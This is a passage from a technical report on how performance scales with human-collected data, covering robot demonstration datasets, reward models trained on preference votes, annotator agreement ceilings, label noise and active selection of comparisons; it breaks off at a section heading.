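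The plan worked, but it tested a rule of thumb rather than the fitted equation, which the researchers did not use to predict a score for either new task. Their one numerical forecast was that a score of 0.99 on the mouse task would require 1,191 environment–object pairs, and they left it for others to check. At 50 demonstrations per pair, that is about 60,000 demonstrations, more than they collected in the whole project.

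That forecast depends heavily on one measurement, the score at 32 pairs. A power law fitted to the mouse results for 1 to 16 pairs predicts 0.82 at that point, but the measured score was 0.92. Under that fit, reaching 0.99 would take about 9,800 pairs instead of 1,191. The researchers also left out a floor because six data points were too few to justify another fitted number, and any floor above 0.01 would make the target unreachable.

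The law also depends on the model used. The policy scored 0.90 on pouring when its vision component was pretrained on other images, but only 0.03 when the same component was trained from scratch on the same demonstrations.

### What an average over 131 studies hides

Most robotics papers report demonstrations, not rooms. Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, went through 327 papers and fitted a power law with a floor to each experiment that measured success at three or more sizes. Across 131 studies of data size, the mean exponent was −0.276, with a 95% interval of −0.317 to −0.236. Halving the error above the floor therefore takes

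2^(1/0.276) ≈ 12 times the data

or between 9 and 19 times at the two ends of the interval.

The interval describes uncertainty about the mean, not the range that a new project should expect. Its width implies a standard deviation of about 0.24 between studies, nearly as large as the mean itself. The median exponent is −0.217, for which halving takes 24 times the data. The averages for different kinds of study also differ:

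| Studies | Number | Mean exponent | Data needed to halve the error above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks seen in training | 15 | −0.389 | 6 times |
| Tasks not seen in training | 27 | −0.155 | 88 times |
| Real robots | 24 | −0.357 | 7 times |
| Simulated robots | 72 | −0.262 | 14 times |

The gap between seen and unseen tasks fits the finding that familiar settings are easier to master than new ones. However, the groups used different robots and methods, so novelty may not explain the whole gap.

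The average is probably too optimistic because it leaves out experiments in which data did not help. Sartor and Thompson kept only exponents between −1 and 0, a range that covered 87% of the studies they reviewed. The 131 studies also come from only about 20 papers. Curves from one paper often share a robot and a training method, so they provide less information than the same number of separate experiments, and the true interval may be wider.

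Individual fits are also weak. The formula has three adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through any three points that curve the right way. In a typical study, the largest dataset was ten times the smallest. At the mean exponent, a tenfold increase in data reduces the error above the floor by slightly less than half.

### Copying expert players in games

Games make it easy to test whether such laws predict results. *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games* (2023) trained models to copy expert play in Atari games and in NetHack, a dungeon game. The experts were programs rather than people. As training compute increased, with model size and data growing together, the best achievable loss fell as a power law plus a constant. The researchers forecast what several larger NetHack models would need, then trained them and got the predicted loss or game score.

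This is better evidence that performance can be forecast than the robot experiments, but it doesn't show how much human play to budget for. A program can play as many games as the computers allow, whereas people must be paid for each extra hour.

### From thousands of demonstrations to thousands of hours

Robot datasets have since become much larger. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used over a million demonstrations collected by people operating one type of robot made by AgiBot, where some of the team work. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (2025) describes an even larger collection from homes, warehouses and workplaces. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) trained on first-person video of people at work, with software that tracked their hands and converted the movements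 into robot actions. *Motus2* (2026) did something similar with stereo video.

| Source | Human data | Result as data grew | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 100,000 to 1 million robot demonstrations | Average robot score rose from 0.47 to 0.58 | None known |
| Generalist AI | Up to 270,000 hours | Error in predicting actions fell as a power law | None known; company blog |
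| Zheng and colleagues | 1,000 to 20,000 hours of video | Prediction error fell equally per doubling; robot task completion rose from 0.30 to 0.71 | *Motus2* found the same shape for prediction error |
| *Motus2* | 2,000 to 20,000 hours of video | Prediction error fell equally per doubling | Agrees with Zheng and colleagues |

Performance can improve predictably with more demonstrations but still improve slowly. Shi and colleagues fitted 1 − score = 1.24 n^(−0.08), and the points lie close to the line. With that exponent, halving the shortfall (1 − score) takes about 5,800 times as many demonstrations. The fit includes a model with no robot pretraining; a fit to the three pretraining sizes alone suggests nearly 1,000 times. They kept the collection varied at every size, so the larger sets mostly added examples of situations that the smaller sets already covered, and that kind of growth did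 little in the pouring experiment.

Zheng and colleagues found a more encouraging trend. Their loss followed

L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln D

The paper defines D as hours, but its formula would then give a negative loss at 20,000 hours, so D must be in thousands of hours. Each doubling of D lowers the loss by about 0.002. The fitted line reaches zero at about 3 million hours, so the loss has to flatten before then. The paper reports no evidence of diminishing returns, although a constant gain per doubling means that each additional hour helps less. Robot task completion, averaged over five tasks, rose by about 0.09 per doubling.

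The agreement with *Motus2* covers only prediction error, which can be a poor guide to what a robot will do. In the pouring experiment, a policy trained with LoRA had a lower prediction error than a fully fine-tuned one (0.0049 against 0.0060) but scored worse on the robot (0.72 against 0.90). Zheng and colleagues did find that error tracked robot performance across their five data sizes. *$\lambda_0$* (2026), which used a humanoid robot, also fitted a straight line to loss against the logarithm of human data, but calls the fit merely descriptive. In *Mind to Hand* (2025), a law fitted to robot data closely predicted the measured validation losses, though this comparison also covered only loss, not task success.

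In April 2026, Generalist AI reported that a successor model trained on over half a million hours of data averaged 99% success with about one hour of robot data per task. The earlier model's success rate was 64% on the same tasks. The company had also increased computation and changed its training methods, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the extra hours.

The amount of useful data in an hour of demonstrations also varies. In *HumanEgo* (2026), the same policy learned to serve bread with a 65% success rate from 30 minutes of remote-controlled robot data and a 95% success rate from 30 minutes of human video. The human recordings had less idle time and more varied movements. In *Teach and Grow*, Nie, Liu and Wang (2026) propose counting only the experience that a robot can still reuse in a new scene. They expect both future errors and the teaching needed for each new task to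 fall as power laws in the amount of reusable experience, but this is still a hypothesis.

### Which kinds of variety help

The newest and largest collections don't show whether variety or volume causes the gains, because both usually grow together. Zheng and colleagues took most of their video from a set with 9,869 scenes and 43,237 objects, and they did not vary hours and scenes separately. Generalist AI states that quality and diversity matter more than volume, but prediction errors differ by less than 5% across the eight pretraining sets it compares. The lowest error on its generalisation tests came from recordings of specific tasks, not from the "do-anything" recordings.

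Shi and colleagues tested the effect of variety by drawing three samples, each a tenth of their dataset. The average robot score was 0.33 with a sample from only a tenth of the scenarios, 0.36 with one limited to the tasks most relevant to the tests, and 0.46 with a random sample from every task. The random sample did best even though 59% of its episodes contained the skills that the tests required, against 71% for the sample limited to relevant tasks. Limiting the scenarios lowered scores more than limiting the tasks when the tests involved visual distractions or new objects and surroundings.

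Variety in robots seems less necessary. Shi and colleagues compared a model pretrained only on the AgiBot robot with one pretrained on a public collection from 22 types of robot. They fine-tuned both on a simulated arm that only the public collection included. The AgiBot model was slightly worse with 125 demonstrations per task, equal with 250 and better with more. This suggests that a team can do without data from many types of robot, but it doesn't show that such data are useless, because the two collections also differ in quality.

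Variety among demonstrators can even do harm. Two operators may move a cup along the same path at different speeds, so the policy is trained on similar images paired with different actions. When Shi and colleagues adjusted the recordings to make speeds more consistent but kept the different paths, the average score rose from 0.46 to 0.53. They estimate that matching this gain by adding data would have taken 2.5 times as much pretraining data. The people who collected the pouring demonstrations reached a similar view from experience and advise collectors to agree on how to move and how long each task should take.

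## On which tasks does more feedback stop helping?

More comparisons tend to keep helping when one of the two answers is demonstrably wrong, provided the reward model is large enough. They stop helping much sooner when the test is to predict which of two acceptable answers other people will like. Alibaba's Qwen team found both results in *WorldPM*, an experiment that used about 15 million comparisons. A curve can also flatten because the test is unsuitable or the model is too small, so a flat curve doesn't always mean that more feedback can't help.

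### Fifteen million pairs from forum votes

The Qwen team took its comparisons from Stack Exchange, where users vote answers up or down. For each question, the researchers sampled two answers with different net votes and recorded the more popular one as preferred. They counted the asker's acceptance of an answer as one more upvote. People supplied the judgements, but most voters never chose between those two answers directly, and an early answer may collect more votes just because more people see it.

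The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. Its accuracy on RewardBench was 84.4% with Stack Exchange, 77.0% with Reddit and 69.0% with Quora. Pairs from Stack Exchange's mathematics board alone gave 83.3%, so variety of topic mattered much less here than variety of rooms and objects does for robots.

The main experiment trained reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, using each preference pair only once. It measured their Bradley–Terry loss on 12 test sets, none of which came from Stack Exchange.

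| What the test requires | Test sets | Who or what decided the right answer | Loss as training data grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting a planted flaw, such as a factual error or an off-topic reply | 3 | The way researchers built the flawed answer | Fell as a power law at all three model sizes |
| Picking the correct solution in coding, mathematics, science, general knowledge or instruction following | 6 | A known solution or an automatic check | 1.5 billion: no improvement; 7 billion: mixed; 72 billion: fell consistently |
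| Predicting a preference | 3 | Website users, trained annotators or GPT-4 | Levelled off quickly or rose at all three sizes |

On the tests with known solutions, the 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly at simple coding tasks and at following explicit instructions, but its loss rose on harder coding problems and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The 72-billion-parameter model was learning to judge answers to these harder problems from the same forum votes, so a team that ran its pilot on the smaller model would have wrongly concluded that the votes could not teach a reward model to do this.

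Training loss for the largest model also dropped suddenly after about 12.6 million pairs. The Qwen team believes the model had learned a more general way to represent preferences, but did not test this explanation. A curve fitted to the first 10 million pairs would not have predicted the drop.

In the third row of the table, models trained on Stack Exchange votes stopped getting better at predicting other judges' preferences. This does not show a limit on learning preferences, because Stack Exchange votes also reflect taste, and accuracy on held-out pairs from the forum kept improving with more data and larger models. The forum-trained models were still a useful starting point for training on smaller preference datasets.

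### Does length explain the flat curves?

The Qwen team attributes this to a growing mismatch between the reward models and the judges over style, especially length. Stack Exchange voters tend to favour longer answers, and early in training the reward models relied on length even more than the voters did. At a very early stage, a model picked the preferred answer 82% of the time when it was the longer one and 57% of the time when it was the shorter. With more data, the first figure stayed about the same, while the second rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pairs. Much of the extra data therefore trained the models to recognise good short answers, which would lower their scores on a test whose judges reward length.

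To check this, the researchers calculated how well each reward model could predict the test labels if it had help from style:

R = αD + β · Z

D is the difference between the two answers' reward-model scores. Z contains the answers' relative differences in length and in the number of lists, headings and bold passages. For each test, the researchers chose α and β to minimise the loss, so that every reward model made the best possible use of style. They then compared the result with a version with β set to zero.

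The adjustment made a large difference for votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and for GPT-4's labels. The difference grew with training data and model size, as it should if the explanation is right. After the adjustment, the 72-billion-parameter model predicted Arena votes better than the 7-billion-parameter one.

The adjusted loss still did not fall as training data grew. The Qwen team calls this an open question and suspects that the forum's preferences conflict with the judges' in other ways. Length is especially unlikely to be the cause for HelpSteer2, which trained annotators labelled, because adjusting for style hardly changed the results there.

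Mistakes by the judges could add to the problem. In one Arena pair, a user asked whether a + c must divide b + d whenever a divides b and c divides d. It need not, because 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 does not divide 13. The voter preferred an answer that claimed to prove the statement. The reward model scored that answer at −1.84 and the correct one at 0.76, which implies only a 7% chance of the voter's choice. Its loss on this pair was 2.67, compared with 0.69 if it had given each answer a 50% chance. As a reward model gets better at mathematics, its loss on such pairs rises. The Qwen team shows only a few examples, so we don't know how common they are. General overconfidence can't fully explain the problem, because fitting α rescales the scores and would correct for it.

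### When the judge changes the best amount of data

The Qwen team also used the reward models to pick the best of 256 answers from a 7-billion-parameter chat model. AI judges then scored the chosen answers on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. With the 72-billion-parameter reward model, AlpacaEval scores were highest after 0.6 million training pairs, while Arena-Hard scores kept improving until 10 million.

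The instructions to the judges probably explain much of this gap. Arena-Hard's judge must write its own answer first and then look for helpful, relevant and concise responses. AlpacaEval's judge only has to pick the best output from a human perspective, and its raw scores rise strongly with length. As training continued, the reward models chose shorter answers, which helped on Arena-Hard but not on AlpacaEval. The two optima are 9.4 million pairs apart, which would cost about $12 million at $1.30 a comparison, and a team that relied on AlpacaEval would see no benefit from the extra pairs.

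A reward model can score well on a test of correctness by judging style. In one coding test set, the Qwen team found that correct answers from Claude 3 Haiku were usually shorter than its incorrect ones, with a correlation of −0.62 between length and correctness. Favouring short answers could have earned a reward model a high score, so the team removed Claude 3 Haiku's answers from the test.

### The ceiling set by disagreement

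Agreement rates between annotators show roughly where disagreement caps a reward model's accuracy. If a share q of annotators, at least half, prefers the more popular answer in a pair, accuracy on that pair cannot exceed q, and two random annotators agree with probability

a = q² + (1 − q)²

If every pair has the same split, solving for q gives the highest possible accuracy:

q = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

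With 71.4% agreement, q is 83%. But annotators could also agree at that rate if they were unanimous on 43% of pairs and evenly split on the rest. A perfect reward model would then be right on all of the unanimous pairs and half of the others, for an accuracy of 71.4%. All other mixtures give a ceiling between 71.4% and 83%.

Agreement between human judges has stayed between 70% and 80% across quite different kinds of work. Stiennon and colleagues found that labellers agreed on 72% of the summary comparisons in their training data. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, reports 72.6% agreement among the labellers who supplied training data and 77.3% among a separate group. In *GDPval* (2025), professionals compared work from their own occupations, took over an hour per comparison and agreed 71% of the time. In *Learning Query-Specific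 Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, with 71.4% agreement.

| Source | What people compared | Agreement | Range for the accuracy ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Summaries | 72% | 72% to 83% |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Answers to instructions, training labellers | 72.6% | 73% to 84% |
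| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Answers to instructions, separate labellers | 77.3% | 77% to 87% |
| *GDPval* | Professional work | 71% | 71% to 82% |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* | Research reports | 71.4% | 71% to 83% |

The 2026 study of research reports treats its 71.4% agreement rate as a practical upper bound. Its model reached 65.7%, and the paper concludes that most of the remaining error comes from ambiguous pairs. However, the ceiling could be as high as 83%, so the model may have much more room to improve than the paper suggests. Agreement also varied by topic, from 0.50 for law and regulation to 0.35 for the arts, on a chance-corrected scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect agreement.

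Models can agree with people better than people agree with each other. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers rated 900 responses from AI assistants. OpenAI's o3 matched their average rating with an agreement score of 0.58, while individual crowdworkers matched the average of the others with a score of only 0.32. Bai and colleagues found a smaller effect. Their reward model, trained on crowdworkers' choices, agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, perhaps because training averaged out some individual mistakes.

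Discussion can also correct some of the disagreement. Three annotators with PhDs ranked reports for *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), and their agreement rose from 63% to about 85% after discussion. The OpenAI researchers who worked on summaries agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Some of the change may come from people deferring to a confident colleague, but some must come from people noticing errors they had missed.

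A team can narrow the range by collecting labels from five annotators on each pair. At 71.4% agreement, all five would agree on 39% of pairs if every pair had the same split, and on 46% if the pairs were a mixture of unanimous choices and even splits. A few hundred pairs are enough to distinguish these extremes. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports a dataset in which 5% of the queries had five labels each, which adds only about 20% to the number of labels.

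Several labels per test pair can also raise the ceiling. If labelers split 83% to 17% on every pair, the more popular answer matches the majority of three labels 92% of the time. Where labelers are evenly split, extra labels don't make the majority any easier to predict.

### What random errors cost

Random mistakes in the training labels make learning slower, but they do not create a floor under the true error. As in the earlier example with 30% of labels flipped, a share e of random errors shrinks a preference's margin over 50% to 1 − 2e times its true size. With n labels, the sampling error in a share near one half is about 1 / (2√n). For a margin m to be z times as large as this error, a team needs

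n = z² / (4m²)

If a fraction e of the labels are wrong, the margin m shrinks to (1 − 2e)m, and the number of labels needed, n, grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − 2e)². For example, detecting a 60% to 40% preference at two standard errors takes 100 labels if all of them are correct. If a quarter are wrong, the recorded split is 55% to 45%, and the team needs 400 labels.

| Share of labels flipped at random | Labels needed, compared with no errors | Cost of matching 10,000 correct labels at $1.30 each |
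|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 times | $13,000 |
| 10% | 1.6 times | $20,000 |
| 25% | 4 times | $52,000 |
| 40% | 25 times | $325,000 |

The same factor appears when a model learns from many different pairs. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, studied a simplified policy with d adjustable numbers. They proved that its shortfall from the best policy is at most of the order of

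(1 / (1 − 2e)) × √(d / n)

Keeping this bound constant requires n to grow in proportion to 1 / (1 − 2e)². Their proof assumes that the training answers cover the relevant features well and that the developer knows e. It uses a corrected loss,

((1 − e) × loss for the recorded choice − e × loss for the opposite choice) / (1 − 2e)

which equals the error-free loss on average. The correction stops random flips from distorting the estimate, but it can't restore the information they destroyed. For a related classification problem, *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* (2024) proved that no training method can avoid this dependence on the error rate.

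In a scaling law, n noisy labels therefore count as (1 − 2e)²n correct ones:

L(n) = E + A[(1 − 2e)²n]^(−b)

The curve moves to the right on a logarithmic scale, but its exponent and floor stay the same. Errors in the test labels instead change the measured accuracy. If a fraction e of those labels is wrong, a reward model with true accuracy c will have a measured accuracy of e + (1 − 2e)c. With 10% errors, a true accuracy of 90% is measured as 82%, and each percentage point of real improvement appears as 0.8 points.

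Flipping 30% of labels, as Shen and colleagues did, should therefore have the same effect as halving the dataset 2.6 times. If each doubling adds one to two points of accuracy, reward models would lose roughly three to five points. That fits most of their results, but their biggest model lost much more on Anthropic's data. Large networks can memorise individual wrong labels, and the simple formula doesn't account for this.

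### Errors on close pairs and errors that lean one way

Real annotators make more mistakes when two answers are similar in quality, and these mistakes do less harm than the formula implies. *ROPO* (2024) describes an equal error rate on every pair as the standard assumption in this field. Suppose half of a dataset consists of clear pairs, where 95% of people prefer the same answer, and half consists of close pairs, where 55% do. In both columns on the right, annotators get 20% of all labels wrong.

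| Pairs | Correct labels for the better answer | Errors spread evenly | All errors on close pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 95% | 77% | 95% |
| Close | 55% | 53% | 51% |

If the errors all fall on close pairs, the reward model learns as much from the clear pairs as before. It learns almost nothing from the close pairs, but getting them wrong does little harm because the two answers have similar scores. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a 55% preference corresponds to a score difference of 0.2, while a 95% preference corresponds to 2.9. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) assumes that errors are more likely near the boundary between preferred and rejected answers, so the examples furthest from the boundary tend to be labeled correctly. Aouad and colleagues also added noise mainly to close pairs, and changing a third of their labels in this way did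 not change the basic shape of their scaling curve.

Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence labels improved their reward models less than confident ones did, but were still worth including. Dropping the labellers who agreed least with the researchers also didn't help. The Qwen team compared training on Stack Exchange pairs separated by one or two votes with training on pairs separated by at least 11. Models trained on the close pairs predicted Arena votes slightly better (63.1% against 62.5%). They scored about five points lower on RewardBench but about four points higher on another benchmark, so a small vote margin was not a reliable sign of a bad label.

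More labels do not correct a bias that annotators share. Suppose people score the longer of two answers 0.5 higher than it deserves. A shorter answer that is really better by 0.3 should win 57% of comparisons, but with this bias it wins only 45%. Going from 100 labels to 10,000 reduces the error in estimating that 45% from about five points to half a point, which only increases confidence in the wrong ranking.

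Reward models learn consistently reversed labels very well. The Qwen team trained a model only on Stack Exchange pairs where another reward model had scored the less popular answer much higher. The trained model chose the wrong answer on 84% of RewardBench. Its training labels all came from real votes, but they all contradicted the other reward model's scores.

Feedback can also be biased because people like something that doesn't help them. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025), users' preferences did not accurately predict which plans would help them answer mathematics and trivia questions, whether the researchers measured help by accuracy, speed or both. Reward models often agreed with one another on more than 80% of the plans, probably because they were trained on similar data, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

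### Finding the cause of a plateau

A flat curve can mean that the reward model has reached the limit set by annotator disagreement, that the test rewards something the training labels do not, or that the model is too small to learn more from the data. All three can produce the same graph, but each calls for spending the budget on something different.

| Cause | What usually happens with a larger model | What usually happens with labels that match the test better | Result on other tests |
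|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among the test's judges | No gain | No gain | May still improve |
| Test and training labels reward different things | Little gain, or a loss | Improvement | Often still improves |
| Model too small | Improvement | Depends on the task | Hard tests stall before easy ones |

With 800,000 Stack Exchange pairs, the 7-billion-parameter model predicted 62.8% of Arena votes, and with 2 million it predicted 63.1%. The Qwen team trained a model of the same size on an open collection of about 800,000 general preference pairs, and it reached 65.5%. That model saw its data at least twice, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that disagreement among voters wasn't what kept the forum-trained model near 63%.

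*Skywork-Reward-V2* provides stronger evidence. On the same Arena test, its smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 65.3%, and its 8-billion-parameter model scored 70.6%. The two projects' figures appear comparable, since an older reward model, ArmoRM, scored 60.2% in one and 60.6% in the other. So neither a lack of parameters nor disagreement among voters can explain a plateau at 63%. Skywork's training pairs came from more than 40 public sources, though, and some may closely resemble Arena votes. The true ceiling is unknown because Arena normally records only one vote per pair.

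Relying on a single reward model can make the accuracy ceiling look much lower than it is. *DualEval* (2026) tested two reward models on the same pairs, all of which had a clear human winner. On general prompts, a public model predicted the winner 59.6% of the time and a proprietary one 74.2%. For mathematics, the figures were 70.8% and 87.5%, though from only 120 pairs. A team with only the public model might have stopped collecting general comparisons at 60%, even though people's choices were at least 14 points more predictable.

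More feedback can stop helping for several reasons at once. Bai and colleagues' reward models were less accurate when both answers were good, partly because of near-ties. Bai and colleagues also suggest that telling sophisticated answers apart may require a more capable model, and that the training data contained few excellent answers. A larger model could help with the first of these two problems and more comparisons between excellent answers with the second, but neither would make a real tie predictable.

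Looking for the cause of a plateau usually costs less than doubling the dataset. Without buying new training labels, a team can train a larger reward model on the comparisons it already has, then score it and the current model on a second test with a different judge. Collecting five new labels on each of 500 test pairs would cost $3,250 at $1.30 per label and would show how often people disagree. If accuracy is well below the range that this disagreement allows, and a larger model doesn't help, the team should check whether the test measures the qualities its annotators prefer before ordering more of the same comparisons.

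## Can fewer, better-chosen or cheaper labels do the same work?

A team can reduce the number of human labels it needs by choosing more carefully which pairs people judge, mixing in cheaper labels from an AI model, or starting from a more capable model. The largest measured saving is about tenfold, but it comes from simulated choices, and the claim that it would grow to a thousandfold depends on a very long extrapolation.

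### A constant saving or a growing one

Suppose the removable error is A₁n₁^(−b₁) with an old method and A₂n₂^(−b₂) with a new one. Setting the two equal gives the new method's data-efficiency gain:

n₁ / n₂ = c × n₂^(b₂/b₁ − 1), with c = (A₁/A₂)^(1/b₁)

If the exponents are equal, the new method only shifts the curve, and the gain is c at every dataset size. A method that needs 1,000 labels where the old one needed 10,000 will also need 1 million where the old one needed 10 million. If the new exponent is larger, the curve is steeper and the gain grows with the data. For example, if the old exponent were 0.2 and the new one 0.3, a tenfold gain at 1,000 labels would become a hundredfold gain at 100,000.

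The better architectures and optimisers that Hestness and colleagues tested lowered the error curve without making it steeper, and random labelling errors raise it. A steeper curve would help a labelling budget more, because it could make targets affordable that would still be too expensive if the number of labels needed fell only by a constant factor.

### Asking about the most informative pair

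Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind claim in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) to have made performance improve faster as labels are added. They trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters on up to 200,000 choices, one per prompt. The prompts covered writing, coding, science and other subjects.

A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback simulated human choices. It scored both answers, converted the difference in scores into a Bradley–Terry probability, and drew the choice at random with that probability. The same reward model then estimated the trained policy's win rate against its starting version on 1,000 other prompts.

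They compared four ways of collecting choices:

| Method | Model that writes the answers | When training happens | Pair that the simulator judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting model | Once, after all choices are in | Random |
| Periodic | Latest policy | From scratch after every 25,600 choices | Random |
| Online | Latest policy | After every 64 choices | Random pair from 16 answers |
| Information-directed exploration | Latest policy | After every 64 choices | Pair from 16 answers on which an ensemble disagrees most |

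All the comparisons in offline collection involve answers from the starting model, so they provide little information about the better answers the policy learns to write later. The other methods keep collecting comparisons of the policy's current answers.

Information-directed exploration repeats these steps:

1. The policy writes 16 answers to each of 64 prompts, which gives 120 possible pairs per prompt.
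2. An ensemble of 100 small networks, all reading the same internal features of the reward model, predicts the winner of each pair. The algorithm selects the pair for which the predicted probabilities vary most.
3. The simulator judges the 64 selected pairs.
4. The reward model updates on those choices, and then each network in the ensemble updates separately.
5. The policy trains on the judged pairs, and also on the answers to each prompt that the reward model scores highest and lowest.
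6. The policy writes 16 answers to each of 64 further prompts and trains on the reward model's scores alone, without new choices.

The ensemble is used to find pairs on which its networks disagree, not pairs they all predict will be close. If all 100 networks give an answer a 50% chance of winning, the variance is zero, and the choice adds little information because the networks already predict a near coin toss. If half predict 90% and half predict 10%, the variance is 0.16, and the choice will show which half is closer to the truth. For a prompt asking whether a remark about drinking water was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

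When the policy trains on a pair of answers Y and Y′, the signal for Y is

P(Y preferred to Y′) − 1/2 + ε

A positive signal makes the policy more likely to write Y, and a negative one makes it less likely. Without the bonus ε, a predicted preference of 73% gives the better answer +0.23 and the worse one −0.23. Adding a hypothetical ε of 0.05 changes these signals to +0.28 and −0.18. Online training without the bonus improved for a while and then collapsed. Lowering the learning rate or reverting to an earlier policy also avoided the collapse, but gave worse results than the bonus did.

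Training also applies a KL penalty to the policy, but for moving away from a running average of its own recent parameters. This penalty makes the policy change more slowly without limiting how far it can eventually move from the starting model.

### How much the tenfold gain would save

Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. At $1.30 per human comparison, those choices would cost less than $26,000 instead of $260,000. Earlier experiments on active learning, in which an algorithm selects the examples to label, showed gains of two to five times but used a narrower variety of prompts, according to Asghari and colleagues' review of the literature.

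Many teams would save less than tenfold, because they don't collect all their comparisons offline. Meta, for example, kept taking new answers from its latest chat model, which is closer to the periodic method. That method also did much better than offline training in this experiment.

The gain might also be smaller with human annotators. As in experiments with a gold reward model, the simulator supplied both the training choices and the final win rates, so a policy that learned the simulator's quirks would score well. Human annotators differ in their judgments, and they might find the pairs the ensemble disagrees on hard to judge.

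Online collection would change how annotators work, because each round has to finish before the next can start. Collecting 20,000 comparisons in batches of 64 takes 313 rounds. If a comparison takes ten minutes, as in WebGPT, and 64 people work at the same time, the whole collection takes about 52 hours. A vendor that delivers comparisons in weekly batches could not work this way.

Asghari and colleagues say they do not intend to give enough detail for others to reproduce the results. They developed all four methods by trial and error, so some of the gain may also come from tuning one method better than another.

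### Testing the thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project that exploration with 1 million choices would match offline training with 1 billion. They fitted each method's win rate with

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b)

where a is the number of choices at which the policy wins half the time against its starting version, and b is the exponent. The share of comparisons that the policy loses, 1 − w, is then a power law with no floor.

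The two stated gains imply how much steeper one curve must be than the other. Setting the win rates equal gives

(n_off / a_off)^(b_off) = (n_exp / a_exp)^(b_exp)

so n_off grows in proportion to n_exp raised to the power r = b_exp / b_off. Between the two points, the exploration data grow from 20,000 to 1 million and the equivalent offline data grow from 200,000 to 1 billion. Therefore

r = log(10⁹ / 200,000) / log(10⁶ / 20,000) = log 5,000 / log 50 ≈ 2.2

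The projection holds only if the exponent for exploration is about 2.2 times the exponent for offline training. The next table starts from a tenfold gain at 20,000 choices and shows how the gain at 1 million choices depends on this ratio.

| Ratio of exponents | Gain at 1 million choices |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 times |
| 1.5 | 71 times |
| 2.0 | 500 times |
| 2.2 | about 1,000 times |
| 2.5 | 3,500 times |

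The gain of 1,000 depends on extrapolating the exploration curve to only five times the 200,000 choices in the experiment, but the offline curve to 5,000 times. If the true offline exponent is 20% larger than the fitted one, the gain falls to about 240, and if it is 20% smaller, the gain rises to about 8,400. Such an error would be hard to see in the data. For example, a tenfold increase in choices cuts the losses by 21% with a hypothetical offline exponent of 0.10 and by 24% with 0.12.

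The formula also assumes that both policies would eventually win every comparison, which is unlikely because some prompts have a short correct answer that the starting model already gives. If the best possible answer can do no better than tie with the starting model's on a tenth of prompts, the win rate can't pass 95%. The projected gain would shrink if exploration approached that ceiling while offline training was still improving. If offline training levelled off at a lower win rate than exploration, no number of offline choices could match exploration, and the gain would be infinite.

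A steeper curve is plausible, because online collection keeps finding new answers to compare. But nobody would pay $1.3 billion for a billion offline comparisons, so a thousandfold gain would not save a team that much money. A team would learn more from the win rate that exploration reaches with a million choices, and estimating it requires a much shorter extrapolation.

### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

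A team with a fixed budget can also buy a mixture of expensive and cheap labels. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) tested such mixtures on two-answer benchmark questions about science, reading comprehension and everyday situations. The expensive labels were the benchmarks' own answers, at an assumed price of 1 unit each, and the cheap labels came from a 500-million-parameter language model, at 0.10 units each. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 first on the cheap labels and then on the expensive ones.

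The best mixture depended on the budget:

| Budget in units | Accuracy with the best mixture | Share of labels that were cheap |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 60% | All |
| 65 | 70% | All |
| 257 | 77% | 90% |
| 1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| 4,097 | 87% | None |

With 65 units, a team could buy either 650 cheap labels or 65 good ones, which were too few for the model to learn the task. With 257 units, the best mixture was roughly 1,200 cheap labels and 135 good ones, which split the budget about evenly. With 4,097 units, the team could afford enough good labels to do without cheap ones. Mallen and Belrose found much the same pattern when they varied the price of the cheap labels.

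Good labels probably win at large budgets because a small model consistently mislabels the same kinds of question, and the larger model learns to repeat those mistakes. Cheap labels then bring quick progress at first but leave a higher minimum error. Random errors can't explain the result. If errors were random, labels at a tenth of the price would be the better buy at any budget, provided that more than about 66% of them were correct. In one of the tests, 70% were correct, which would make ten cheap labels worth 1.6 good ones.

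Choosing which examples received good labels helped only a little. Mallen and Belrose gave them to the examples the model was least certain about after training on cheap labels. This raised accuracy from 77% to 79% with a budget of 257 units and made no difference at the two larger budgets. Adding two worked examples to each prompt helped more in some cases, raising accuracy from 70% to 75% with a budget of 65 units. Most of these differences are close to the variation between repeated runs.

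The budgets leave out the 8,000 correct answers used to train the small model on each task, which would cost 8,000 units at the assumed price. Those answers were used to simulate a cheap annotator, but a team that had to train its own small model would pay for them. The best mixture may also be different for preferences, because the questions tested here had known answers.

### What AI labels add

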